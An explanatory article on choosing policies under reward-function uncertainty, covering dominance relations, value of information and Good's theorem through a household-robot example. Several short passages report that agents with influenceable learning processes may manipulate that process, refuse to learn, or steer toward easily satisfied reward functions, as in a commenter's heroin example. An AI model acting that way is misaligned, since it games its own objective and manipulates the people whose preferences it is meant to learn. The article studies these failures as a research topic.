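# Choosing a policy when the correct reward function is uncertain: expected dominance and pointwise dominance

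## What is compared when the correct reward function is unknown?

A reward function assigns a number to each complete course of events an agent might go through, with better courses scoring higher. In standard reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns to act by collecting reward, a designer supplies one reward function and the agent looks for behaviour that scores well on it. An agent faces reward uncertainty when it should maximise only one of several candidate functions but does not know which. It still has to act, and it may learn from some of its actions which function is correct.

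The correct reward function is often unknown because good reward functions are hard to write. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare writing one to designing the scoring of a game. A designer starts with a simple proxy, watches the agent find an easy way to score on it, adds requirements and tries again. Many researchers therefore let the agent learn the function, often from people, but the agent is uncertain about the function while it is still learning. Uncertainty also remains when a language model does the scoring. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such a model as only approximately correct and represents the error as a probability distribution over reward functions.

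An agent with a single reward function can compare two policies by their expected scores. With several candidate reward functions, each policy has an expected score under each candidate, and the policy that scores higher under one may score lower under another.

### Histories, policies and states of the world

In the formal setting of Armstrong and colleagues, the agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this a fixed number of times, n. The full sequence a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ is a complete history, and any shorter initial part of it is a partial history. A policy specifies what the agent does after each possible partial history. A reward function R assigns a real number R(h) to every complete history h.

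The state of the world is everything the agent's policy does not affect, including how the environment will respond to each action. A policy and a state together determine the complete history. If the policy leaves some choices to chance, the outcomes of those choices count as part of the state. This description also covers random environments, because Armstrong and colleagues prove that a probability distribution over deterministic environments can reproduce the probability a random environment gives to every observation. The agent's prior is the probability it gives to each state before it acts.

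Decision theorists usually represent choices under uncertainty as a table of acts and states. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of choosing between a year on a boat and a year at home. The year on the boat has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, and each state has probability one half. The year at home has a utility of 100 either way, so the boat has the higher expected utility, 110 compared with 100. In that table, each combination of act and state has one number. When the reward function is uncertain, each combination has one number for each candidate function, and only the number from the correct function counts.

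A household robot makes a convenient example. In Armstrong's 2018 post *Reward function learning*, a robot can cook or wash, and its owner wants one of the two. The robot gives each possibility a probability of one half. Its observations do not reveal the owner's wish until it enters the owner's room, where the owner will tell it. Suppose that the day is long enough for one thorough job, and that a thorough job scores 4 on the function for that task and 0 on the other function. Under what will be called the *ask* policy, the robot goes to the owner first and then spends the day on whichever task the owner names. Its scores are these, with the correct function's score in bold:

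| Ask policy | Owner wants cooking | Owner wants washing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking function | **4** | 0 |
| Washing function | 0 | **4** |

The zeros are real scores, because the cooking function gives a number to every history, including the one in which the owner wants clean floors and the robot never touches the stove.

The owner in this example has decided before the robot does anything. The correct function therefore depends only on the state of the world, and the robot's question reveals it without changing it. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process with this property uninfluenceable. The post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* has a nearly equivalent formulation, in which all uncertainty about the correct function is uncertainty about the state in which the agent starts.

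Assuming that the learning process is uninfluenceable is an idealisation, and a fairly strong one when the agent learns from people. In the discussion under *Reward function learning*, Armstrong points out that asking someone about their preferences informs the agent, but also informs the person and gives them preferences they did not have before. He sees no clean way to separate these effects. An uninfluenceable learning process can also be a bad one. For example, a robot built to follow an infant's random answers would have an uninfluenceable learning process. "Correct" here means only that the function is the one the agent is supposed to maximise.

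### The value of a policy

The basic way of scoring policies in this setting goes back to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey's worry was that an agent built to collect rewards has a goal that does not match human goals. He proposed *value learners*, agents that maximise an initially unknown utility function, provided that their designers specify what counts as evidence about it. As the LessWrong entry *value learning* quotes him, the designer gives the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each one given any history. (A utility function here does the same work as a reward function.)

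To evaluate an action, a value learner considers every complete history that might follow. It weights each history by its probability, and scores it by the candidate functions in proportion to how probable each would be *at the end of that history*. In the notation of Armstrong and colleagues, the value of a policy π is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid \pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h).$$

The term P(R | h) is the learning process, which assigns each reward function R a probability of being correct, given a complete history h.

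These probabilities are the ones held at the end of the history, not at the moment of choice, and the difference can change which plan scores best. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Suppose the right delivery is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and finding out where the customer is reduces the value by 0.1. A drone that judged every plan by its present half-and-half mixture of the two functions would score any delivery at 0.5 and finding out first at 0.4, so it would guess. Under Dewey's rule, guessing still scores 0.5, but finding out first scores 0.9 because the drone ends up knowing which function is correct and satisfying it. The same essay objects that value learners are computationally unrealistic and work badly when approximated, which is a fair objection to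 building one but doesn't affect the definition of value.

Armstrong and colleagues note that the inner sum defines a single reward function, which scores each history by the mixture of candidates appropriate to that history, and V is the expectation of this function. The function need not be one of the candidates, or even a fixed mixture of them, because the weights change with what the agent has found out.

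When the correct function depends only on the state of the world, the formula becomes simpler. Write R_s for the function that is correct in state s, and h(π, s) for the history that policy π produces there:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_s P(s)\,R_s\big(h(\pi,s)\big).$$

For the ask policy this is ½ · 4 + ½ · 4 = 4. Only the bold cells enter.

The same table gives two other averages. The *fixed-reward expectation* of a function is its expected score over all states, including those where it is not the correct one. Under the ask policy, the cooking function's fixed-reward expectation is the average of the top row, ½ · 4 + ½ · 0 = 2, and the washing function's is also 2. The *matched expectation* of a function is its expected score over only those states where it is the correct one, which is 4 for both functions under the same policy. The value of a policy is always the average of its matched expectations,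 weighted by the probability that each function is correct, but no such formula gives the value from the fixed-reward expectations.

### Four kinds of dominance

One policy dominates another when it does better on every candidate function. "Better" can refer to several comparisons, and the argument about reward uncertainty depends on which one is meant. In the tables below, each cell gives the ask policy's score, then its rival's, and bold again marks the correct function.

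*Guaranteed dominance*, the most demanding relation, requires one policy's worst possible history to beat the other's best possible history on every candidate function. The rival could be, for example, a clumsy policy under which the robot also asks and obeys but breaks a window on the way, which loses 5 points on both functions.

| Ask / clumsy | Owner wants cooking | Owner wants washing |
|---|---|---|
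| Cooking function | **4 / −1** | 0 / −5 |
| Washing function | 0 / −5 | **4 / −1** |

On either reward function, the ask policy scores at least 0 and the clumsy policy scores at most −1. A robot would therefore still prefer the ask policy if it compared that policy's worst score with the clumsy policy's best score.

Armstrong calls this relation "strict dominance" in his posts on reward learning. Armstrong and colleagues define it in terms of the inferior policy, which "sacrifices reward with certainty" to the superior one. Their definition applies from any partial history onwards and covers every reward function to which the learning process gives a non-zero probability on some complete history.

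Philosophers use a close relative of guaranteed dominance, called superdominance, for a single utility function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, one act superdominates another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best, and the first act does strictly better in at least one state. Pascal's first argument for wagering on God has this form because the worst result of wagering for God is the status quo, which is also the best result of wagering against. Guaranteed dominance does not allow such a tie between one option's worst outcome and the other's best.

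*Pointwise dominance* requires less. One policy scores higher than the other on every candidate function in every state of the world, but the comparison is always within the same state. Replace the broken window with a detour that costs 1 point:

| Ask / detour | Owner wants cooking | Owner wants washing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking function | **4 / 3** | 0 / −1 |
| Washing function | 0 / −1 | **4 / 3** |

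The ask policy scores one point higher than the detour policy in every cell. Its dominance is no longer guaranteed, though, because its worst cooking score is 0 and the detour policy's best is 3. Whether pointwise dominance is also guaranteed depends here on whether the penalty exceeds the 4-point difference that luck makes.

Under *expected dominance*, one policy has a higher fixed-reward expectation than the other for every candidate function. The alternative is now a slow-split policy, under which the robot never asks and spends half the day on each task. It loses time changing tools, so it scores 1 on both functions whatever the owner wants.

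| Ask / slow split | Owner wants cooking | Owner wants washing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking function | **4 / 1** | 0 / 1 |
| Washing function | 0 / 1 | **4 / 1** |

Each row averages 2 for the ask policy and 1 for the slow split, so the ask policy dominates in expectation. It does not dominate pointwise, because it scores lower than the slow split on cooking when the owner wants washing and on washing when the owner wants cooking.

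*Matched dominance* holds when one policy has a higher matched expectation than the other for every candidate function. In a variant of the example, the robot changes tools faster, so splitting the day scores 2 on both functions.

| Ask / split | Owner wants cooking | Owner wants washing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking function | **4 / 2** | 0 / 2 |
| Washing function | 0 / 2 | **4 / 2** |

The ask policy scores 4 and the other policy scores 2 in both bold cells. Both policies now average 2 in each row, so neither dominates the other in expectation.

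Guaranteed dominance implies pointwise dominance, and pointwise dominance implies expected dominance. If policy A has guaranteed dominance over policy B, A's worst score on each candidate function is above B's best score on that function, so A scores higher than B in every possible state. If A scores higher in every state, the weighted average of the differences is positive, so A has the higher fixed-reward expectation on each function. Neither converse holds. The detour policy has pointwise dominance without guaranteed dominance, and the slow split has expected dominance without pointwise dominance.

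Pointwise dominance also implies matched dominance, by the same averaging over fewer states. Matched dominance implies a higher value, because the value is a weighted average of matched expectations. Both steps rely on the correct reward function depending only on the state of the world. They can fail if the learning process is riggable, meaning that the agent's policy can change the process's expected outcome.

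Neither expected dominance nor matched dominance implies the other. The comparison with the quicker split has matched dominance without expected dominance. The reverse happens with a contrary policy, under which the robot asks the owner and then spends the day on the other task. In both states, this policy scores 0 on the correct function and 4 on the incorrect one. Each row averages 2, so the policy dominates the slow split in expectation, but its matched expectations are 0, while the slow split's are 1.

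### Two readings of "worse in expectation"

A policy can be worse in expectation than another in two senses. It can have a lower average score over all states on each candidate reward function, in which case the other policy has expected dominance over it. It can also have a lower value, which means the agent should expect a lower score from whichever function is correct. The two senses coincide when there is only one reward function, which is probably why they are easy to confuse.

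With two possible reward functions, comparing policies on each function separately can give a different result from comparing their values. The ask policy and the contrary policy have the same fixed-reward expectations, 2 for cooking and 2 for washing, but the ask policy's value is 4 and the contrary policy's is 0. Comparing them one function at a time therefore cannot distinguish a robot that always does what its owner wants from one that never does. The contrary policy even beats the slow split on each function separately, although its value is 0 and the slow split's is 1.

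Whether an agent may knowingly choose a policy that is worse in expectation depends on how the policies are compared. The choice can be right if the policy is worse on each candidate function. In Armstrong's example, an agent scores worse on every candidate function than it would by doing nothing, because it first checks which function is correct and then maximises that one. But an agent that aims to maximise the expected score of the correct function should not choose a policy with lower value.

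## How can a policy score worse on every reward function in expectation and still be the right choice?

Armstrong's example comes from a note at the end of his post *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. Most of the post is about agents that can influence which reward function they end up with, and that may therefore choose policies that are certain to be worse on all of them. Armstrong compares policies in the post by guaranteed dominance, and in the note he explains why he did not compare their average scores instead.

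Two reward functions, R₀ and R₁, are each correct with probability one half. Under the *idle* policy, the agent does nothing and both functions stay at 0. Under the *check-first* policy, the agent finds out which function is correct and then maximises it, which raises that function to 1 and lowers the other to −2. Checking always gives the right answer and doesn't itself reduce either reward.

These numbers could plausibly arise with the household robot. Suppose mopping puts the kitchen out of use for the day and cooking spatters grease on the floors. Each job then does harm according to the other job's reward function, while a robot that stays in its cupboard does neither good nor harm under either one.

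### The scores that count

Each cell below gives the check-first policy's score and then the idle policy's, with the correct function in bold.

| Check first / idle | R₀ is correct | R₁ is correct |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | **1 / 0** | −2 / 0 |
| R₁ | −2 / 0 | **1 / 0** |

Each row averages ½ · 1 + ½ · (−2) = −½ for the check-first policy and 0 for the idle policy, so the idle policy has expected dominance. But a policy's value depends only on the bold cells. The check-first policy's matched expectations are both 1 and the idle policy's are both 0, so the check-first policy has matched dominance. Its value is 1 and the idle policy's is 0, so an agent that wants the highest expected score on the correct function should choose the check-first policy.

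The −2 in the top row is the cooking function's score for a day on which the owner wanted clean floors and got them. The kitchen was out of use, but the owner did not want a meal. (The score would matter if each function represented a different person, one of whom still wanted a meal.) The size of the penalty does not affect the value of checking first. If the incorrect function's score were −1,000, each fixed-reward expectation would drop to −499.5, but that value would still be 1. The penalty would matter only if the check could give the wrong answer.

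The idle policy's expected dominance also depends on the prior, although checking first is the right choice under every prior. If p is the probability that R₀ is correct, the check-first policy has a fixed-reward expectation of 3p − 2 on R₀ and 1 − 3p on R₁. Both are negative, and the idle policy therefore dominates in expectation, only when p is between one third and two thirds. At p = 0.9, for example, the check-first policy averages 0.7 on R₀, so the idle policy no longer dominates it in expectation. For every p, checking first has a value of 1 and doing nothing has a value of 0.

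### Where the extra value comes from

The averages of −½ leave out the connection between what the agent does and which function is correct. To put a number on that connection, let C_R be 1 in the states where R is the correct function and 0 in all others. Its expectation is p_R, the prior probability that R is correct. Let X_R be the score that the policy gets on R in each state. The value of the policy is then

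$$V(\pi)=\sum_R E[C_R X_R].$$

The covariance of two quantities is the expectation of their product minus the product of their expectations. It is positive when they tend to be high together. Applying this definition to each term gives

$$V(\pi)=\sum_R p_R\,E[X_R]+\sum_R \operatorname{cov}(C_R,X_R).$$

The left-hand sum adds up the policy's expected score on each fixed reward function, weighted by the prior probability that the function is correct. The covariances measure how much higher the policy tends to score on each function in the states where that function is correct.

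In Armstrong's example, the product C_R X_R for R₀ is 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so it averages ½. The product of the separate averages is ½ · (−½) = −¼. The covariance is therefore ½ − (−¼) = ¾, and by symmetry it is also ¾ for R₁. The two weighted fixed-reward expectations add up to −½, and adding the two covariances gives −½ + ¾ + ¾ = 1.

There is a quicker way to compute each covariance. If M_R is the matched expectation of R, and U_R is its average score over the states where it is incorrect, then

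$$\operatorname{cov}(C_R,X_R)=p_R(1-p_R)(M_R-U_R).$$

For R₀ this is again ¼ · (1 + 2) = ¾. A heavier penalty on the incorrect function does not change the value, because it raises the covariances by as much as it lowers the fixed-reward expectations.

Two more policies help separate the parts of the formula. An agent could guess, always maximising R₀ without checking, or it could follow the contrary policy of checking which function is correct and then maximising the incorrect one.

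| Policy | Weighted fixed-reward expectations | Sum of covariances | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise R₀ without checking | −½ | 0 | −½ |
| Check, then maximise the correct function | −½ | 3/2 | 1 |
| Check, then maximise the incorrect function | −½ | −3/2 | −2 |

The last three policies have the same weighted fixed-reward expectations, and the best policy in the table does better than the worst only because their covariances differ. The idle policy also dominates the contrary policy in expectation, so being dominated in expectation is not evidence that a policy is good.

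Financial economists use the same decomposition to price assets. Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, writes the price of an asset as

$$p=E(m)E(x)+\operatorname{cov}(m,x).$$

Here x is what the asset pays, and m is the stochastic discount factor, which is high when the investor is consuming little and an extra dollar is worth more. An asset that does badly in a recession is therefore less desirable than one that does badly in a boom, even if both pay the same on average. Insurance has a poor average return, but its payoff covaries positively with m. Bakija, in *Why Is Insurance Good*, points out that people lose money on insurance on average because they have to cover the insurance company's costs. Buying it can still be sensible because it pays out after a loss, when the money is worth most to them.

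In the reward example, C_R plays the same role as Cochrane's discount factor, except that it takes only the values 1 and 0. The check-first agent in Armstrong's example is maximising an expected score, not being cautious, whereas people buy insurance because they are averse to risk.

### Why expected dominance is the wrong test

An appealing but mistaken argument favors the idle policy. Either R₀ or R₁ is correct. If R₀ is correct, only the score on R₀ matters, and the idle policy has the higher expected score on R₀. The same reasoning applies if R₁ is correct, so the idle policy would be better in either case.

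The mistake in the argument is to suppose that R₀ is correct and then use the average of −½, which includes the state in which R₁ is correct. When R₀ is correct, the check-first policy scores 1 on R₀. Reasoning case by case requires the matched expectations, which favour checking in both cases. When statisticians judge a procedure separately at each possible value of an unknown quantity, they likewise average only over the data that value would produce.

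The tempting argument does work if the agent's behaviour has no connection with which function is correct. A robot that will never learn what its owner wants cannot arrange to cook on the right days. All its covariances are then zero, each matched expectation equals the corresponding fixed-reward expectation, and a policy that is worse on every function in expectation is also lower in value. When the covariances aren't zero, the comparison between two policies A and B is

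$$V(A)-V(B)=\sum_R p_R\big(E[X_R^A]-E[X_R^B]\big)+\sum_R\big(\operatorname{cov}_R^A-\operatorname{cov}_R^B\big),$$

where the superscripts and cov_R refer to each policy's own scores. If B has expected dominance, the first sum is negative. A is still the better choice if its advantage in covariance is larger than that shortfall. In Armstrong's example, the shortfall is ½ and the advantage is 3/2.

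Expected dominance would rule out many sensible policies, because random behaviour can match informed behaviour in expectation on every fixed reward function. Suppose an agent gives up a little reward to learn the correct function, then acts on what it has learned. A second agent skips the check and picks at random among the same courses of action, choosing each as often as the informed agent does. If checking reduces reward by the same amount on every function, the random agent's expected reward on each fixed function is higher by exactly that amount. Its policy therefore has expected dominance over the informed agent's, even though the random agent has no information about which function is correct.

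An experiment in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* provides an example. Armstrong and colleagues placed an agent on a small grid and left it uncertain whether it should become a banker or a doctor. The banker function gives 10 for reaching a pile of money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching a stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every turn. The agent can ask its father or its mother which function is correct. In the relevant version, the parents always agree, and the two answers are equally likely. The researchers trained agents by Q-learning, which estimates from repeated trials how much reward each action will lead to. The agents learned to ask the father, who stands closer, and then go to the money or the stethoscope, depending on his answer. This takes three turns and has a value of 5.2.

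Under the same scoring, an agent that ignored both parents and chose by tossing a coin would need only one turn, because the money and the stethoscope are each one step from the start.

| Policy | Banker function, average over all states | Doctor function, average over all states | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the father, then act on the answer | 4.7 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Toss a coin | 4.9 | 0.4 | 2.65 |

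The agent that tosses a coin saves two turns, and its expected score is 0.2 higher than the asking agent's on both reward functions, so its policy has expected dominance. But its value is about half that of asking. The asking agent's weighted fixed-reward expectations sum to 2.45, and the covariances add 2.5 for the banker function and 0.25 for the doctor function, for a total of 5.2.

An agent that ruled out policies by expected dominance would also make inconsistent choices over time. In Armstrong's original example, it would rule out the check-first policy at the start. But if it learned anyway that R₀ was correct, it would go on to maximise R₀, because that would score 1, compared with 0 for stopping. Likewise, it would maximise R₁ if it learned that R₁ was correct. It would therefore have rejected a plan even though it would later want to carry out the rest of that plan, whatever it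 learned.

### What the agent has to be confident of

Armstrong concludes that an unbiased agent can choose a policy that scores worse in expectation on every reward function if it is "confident that the (currently unknown) correct reward will get maximised more" by that policy. "Unbiased" was his earlier word for unriggable.

The covariance formula also holds for learning processes in general, with C_R replaced by P(R | h), the probability that the process assigns to R at the end of the history h. The weight p_R is then the expected value of that probability. If the process is unbiased, the agent's policy cannot change the weights, so a policy that is worse on every function can be the better choice only because of its covariances. An agent with a biased process can also raise its value by shifting the weights towards a function that is easy to score well on.

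"Confident" suits Armstrong's own example, where the agent is certain that the correct function will score 1 instead of 0, but it is too loose as a general condition. The agent needs a higher *expected* score on the correct function, and a high probability of doing better does not guarantee that, because a rare large loss can outweigh frequent small gains. The agent also does not need to be confident about which function is correct. When it adopts the check-first policy, it gives each function a probability of one half, and it only has to expect that its later behaviour will match the answer.

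No commenter on the post disputed the note about expected dominance, but one proposed a rule that conflicts with it. Worried by the post's main example, this reader restated it with an agent that can either give a person heroin or ask first. If the agent gives the heroin, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a reward function that scores giving at 5 and asking at 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns a function that scores giving at −1 and asking at 1. Asking scores 2 points higher on both functions, yet the agent gives the heroin because it compares giving's score of 5 on the first function with asking's score of 1 on the second. To prevent this, the reader suggested that the agent choose actions by its current estimate of the reward function, or by the mean if it has a distribution over several, and update only after seeing the result. Asking beats giving by 2 points under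 any fixed mixture of the two functions, so this agent would ask.

Applied to whole policies, the reader's rule gives the wrong answer in the check-first example. The current mean function, ½R₀ + ½R₁, gives the check-first policy −½ in both states and the idle policy 0, so the agent does nothing. A policy's expected score under this function is the formula's weighted sum of fixed-reward expectations without the covariances. Such an agent would act correctly if told which function was correct but, like the sandwich drone that guessed, would have no reason to find out.

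Armstrong replied that the central problem is that the current estimate depends on the agent's own actions. Armstrong and colleagues later made this point more precise. If a learning process is unriggable, its probabilities on complete histories also determine an expected reward function for every partial history. If it is riggable, the expected reward function at a partial history depends on what the agent will do next, so the agent has no single current estimate to use unless the designer specifies one separately or fixes a default policy.

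For unriggable processes, the reader's rule works if the agent values each reward using its current estimate of the reward function and plans for how that estimate will change. Armstrong proves in *Reward function learning* that, when rewards arrive step by step, the total calculated this way differs from the value of the policy only by a constant that future actions cannot change. A robot that cooks before asking its owner gets half credit for the meal straight away. Scored at the end of the day, it would get full credit or none, which also averages one half. If the robot asks first, it knows the owner's wish when it cooks, so it gets full credit. In the check-first example, the agent likewise earns its reward after the check and receives the full 1.

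## How much must the agent be able to find out?

In Armstrong's example, the check always gives the right answer and doesn't lower the agent's score. A real robot might mishear its owner, and walking to the owner's room takes time it could spend working. Let q be the probability that the check gives the right answer, whichever function is correct, and let c be the amount that checking subtracts from the score on both functions. Suppose for now that the agent always acts on the answer.

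### A check that can be wrong

With probability q, the agent maximises the correct function, which then scores 1. With probability 1 − q, it maximises the other function and the correct one scores −2. The value of checking is therefore

$$q\cdot 1+(1-q)(-2)-c=3q-2-c.$$

Doing nothing has a value of 0, so checking is better only if q is above (2 + c)/3. The check has to be right more than two thirds of the time if it doesn't reduce the reward, and more than 80% of the time if it reduces the reward by 0.4.

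The fixed-reward expectations do not depend on q. The agent maximises R₀ with probability q when R₀ is correct, and by mistake with probability 1 − q when R₁ is correct. These two states are equally likely, so the agent maximises R₀ half the time, and R₀ averages −½ before the cost. The same holds for R₁.

| Accuracy of a free check | Fixed-reward expectation of each function | Value of checking and obeying |
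|---|---|---|
| 1 | −½ | 1 |
| 0.9 | −½ | 0.7 |
| 2/3 | −½ | 0 |
| 0.6 | −½ | −0.2 |
| 1/2 | −½ | −½ |

At q = ½, the answer is no better than a coin toss, and both measures favour doing nothing. When q is between ½ and ⅔, the answer contains some information, but obeying it is still worse than doing nothing. In the covariance formula, the covariances add up to 3q − 3/2, which offsets the weighted average of −½ only once q reaches ⅔.

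The penalty on the incorrect function made no difference when the check was perfect, but it now determines how accurate the check must be. If that function scores −L instead of −2, q must be above (L + c)/(L + 1). With L = 1,000, the check must be right more than 99.9% of the time even if checking loses no reward (c = 0).

### When probabilities act as weights

The useless check illustrates a more general result of Armstrong's. Suppose an agent maximises ½R₀ + ½R₁. Each ½ could be the probability that a function is correct or the weight of that function in a single combined reward function. Armstrong showed that the agent makes the same choices under both readings if it will not learn anything more about which function is correct.

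To see why, suppose that the learning process gives R the same probability p_R after every complete history. The formula for the value of a policy becomes

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R p_R\,R(h)=\sum_R p_R\,E[R(h)\mid\pi].$$

An agent that will learn nothing about which reward function is correct can score a policy by its expected reward under one fixed function, the average of the candidates weighted by the agent's prior. If policy A has a higher expected reward than policy B under every candidate, it also has a higher expected reward under this average, whatever the weights are. Expected dominance is therefore enough for the agent to choose A over B, even if it doesn't know its prior.

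Expected dominance can also be enough to choose between two policies when only the dominating policy involves learning. If the dominated policy doesn't use information, its covariances are zero. The dominating policy then has the higher value unless it misuses what it learns, as the contrary policy does when it asks the owner and does the opposite.

The equivalence breaks down as soon as a check is available. Consider three agents in Armstrong's example:

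- The first is certain that its reward function is the average, ½R₀ + ½R₁.
- The second gives R₀ and R₁ a probability of one half each.
- The third gives a probability of one half each to 1.5R₀ − 0.5R₁ and 1.5R₁ − 0.5R₀, which have the same average.

Without a check, all three agents do nothing, because maximising either R₀ or R₁ would score −½ on that average. But a perfect check of which function is correct is worth nothing to the first agent, 1 to the second and 2.5 to the third. An agent that cannot learn needs only the average of the candidates, but the average leaves out the differences between them that determine how much learning is worth.

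The condition that the agent learns nothing also covers what it observes after its last choice. Suppose the owner fills the fridge only on days when they want a meal. A robot that commits to cooking before opening the fridge scores 4 on the cooking function on those days and 0 on the others, and always scores 0 on the washing function. With even odds, the weighted fixed-reward expectations add up to 1, but the value of the policy is 2. The robot learns what its owner wants too late to change its plan, but cooking still succeeds on the days when the owner wants a meal.

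### How much a check is worth under different priors

Return to the perfect check, and let p be the prior probability that R₀ is correct. Without checking, the agent can maximise R₀, which has a value of 3p − 2, maximise R₁, which has a value of 1 − 3p, or do nothing. The value of perfect information is the amount that knowing the correct function adds to the best of these:

$$1-\max(3p-2,\;0,\;1-3p).$$

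At p = 0.5, the agent's best choice without checking is to do nothing, so the check is worth 1. At p = 0.9, the agent could maximise R₀ without checking and expect 0.7, so the check is worth only 0.3, and the agent should skip it if checking would reduce its reward by more than that. When p is above two thirds, the value of perfect information is 3(1 − p), which is the probability that R₀ is the wrong choice multiplied by the 3 points the agent would lose by that mistake.

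Doing nothing is the best uninformed choice between one third and two thirds, and the idle policy has expected dominance over checking first in the same range. The ranges match because the check-first policy's fixed-reward expectation on each function equals the value of maximising that function without checking. In this example, expected dominance therefore favours doing nothing over checking in exactly the range where a perfect check is most valuable.

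A check must also be more accurate to be useful when the prior is strong. Suppose p = 0.9 and a free check that is right 80% of the time indicates R₁. The probability that R₁ is correct and the check indicates it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that R₀ is correct and the check is mistaken is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. R₀ therefore still has a probability of about 0.69, so the agent should maximise R₀. Since neither result would change what the agent does, the check is worthless even though it is informative.

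A check that is right 90% of the time helps under the same prior. If it indicates R₁, the two functions become equally likely, so the agent does nothing. If it indicates R₀, the agent maximises R₀. This policy has a value of 0.79, compared with 0.7 for maximising R₀ without checking. An agent that always maximised whichever function the check indicated would also get only 0.7.

### Good's theorem

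The agent that gets 0.79 combines the answer with its prior before deciding. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of such an agent's decision. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything they know to one based on a single fact.

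Good's proof compares acting now with observing first. Let H_i be the possible hypotheses, u_ij the utility of act j if H_i is true, and E_k the possible results of the observation. Using the probabilities of the results, the value of acting now is

$$\max_j\sum_k\sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k\mid H_i)u_{ij}.$$

An agent that observes first can choose a different act for each result, so the maximum moves inside the sum over results:

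$$\sum_k\max_j\sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k\mid H_i)u_{ij}.$$

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because the agent can always choose the same act whatever the result. It is larger unless one act is best under every result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to choosing tax rules for the United States. A government that picks the best rules for each state separately cannot do worse, by its own measure, than one that applies the same rules everywhere.

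The theorem covers an uncertain reward function if each hypothesis i is that a particular function is correct and u_ij is the score of act j on that function. This is consistent with the table above, where a free check with an accuracy of 0.6 had a value of −0.2, because that number is the value of checking *and obeying*. An agent that heard the answer and then did nothing would get 0, the same as if it had never asked.

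Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* presents the theorem as a graph of the value of the best uninformed choice against the probability p. In Armstrong's example, the line falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = ⅓, stays flat until p = ⅔, and rises back to 1 at p = 1. An observation moves the agent's probability up or down, but the expected later probability equals the present one. Because the graph is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, its average height at the possible later probabilities is at least its height at the present one. From p = ½, where the height is 0, a check with an accuracy of 0.9 moves the probability to 0.9 or 0.1, where the height is 0.7. A check with an accuracy of 0.6 moves it to 0.6 or 0.4, where the height is still 0.

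Ramsey had the same idea in the 1920s. *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990) proves that free knowledge can raise expected utility and never lowers it. Later work showed that the observation need not make anything certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a robot's impression that its owner probably said "cook". Skyrms then shows that the result holds for any change of belief that the agent regards as genuine learning, which requires its present probabilities to equal the expected value of its later ones.

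### Conditions on the theorem

In Good's theorem, an observation is "free" only if it takes no money or time and loses the agent no other opportunities. The theorem also requires that observing does not change the facts the agent is asking about or the acts available afterwards. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to use it, he says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. Similarly, asking an owner what they want may change their preferences.

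The agent must also expect to use the information well. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the act with the lowest expected utility. Someone who knows they do this may have good reason not to seek the information.

Finally, Good's proof assumes that the probabilities of the states do not depend on which act the agent chooses. Evidential decision theory evaluates each act using the probabilities the agent would have after learning that it had performed that act, and Skyrms shows that Good's theorem then fails. In a version of Newcomb's problem, an experimenter has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if her test predicted that the person would take that box alone. A second, transparent box contains $1,000. The experimenter offers a free look inside the opaque box and warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people offered a look.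 An evidential decision theorist would refuse, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

This condition matters for reward learning because an agent may be able to influence what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues show that such an agent may manipulate the learning process or refuse to learn. An uninfluenceable process avoids this problem.

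Ahmed and Salow describe a more contentious exception. A clock has one hand and 60 unmarked positions, numbered 0 to 59, and a glance narrows the hand's position to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. After a glance, the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even therefore always seems more likely. Suppose a bet on either answer costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. A person should decline both bets before looking, but after looking they would give the losing bet a two-thirds probability of winning and buy it. They can foresee this, so they should refuse to look even though looking is free.

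Good's proof assumes that the possible observations exclude one another, but in the clock example, the evidence from neighbouring positions of the hand overlaps. Some philosophers reject the example because they think people can always tell what their evidence is, and so could work out where the hand was pointing. According to what Wheeler calls Bayesian lore, apparent exceptions to the theorem arise only because learning has hidden costs. Ahmed and Salow prefer to replace the theorem with the advice to "make your act depend on the answer to a question", which the check-first policy follows.

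### Learning one's own values

The agents so far have known every candidate function and how each act would score on it, but not which function is correct. People and institutions are often less clear than that about what they value. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, ask whether an agent with unclear values should clarify them before acting.

In London and Mohseni's opening example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange together and see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. After some thought, they realise that they could divide it in several ways. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one division gives both what they value most. In this step, which London and Mohseni call *value refinement*, the agent splits an act A into two more specific versions, judges their utilities to be u₁ and u₂, and can then choose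 between them.

The result rests on two assumptions. The first, the refinement reflection principle, says that the agent's present utility for A equals what it expects A to be worth to it after reflection:

$$U_0(A)=E[w u_1+(1-w)u_2].$$

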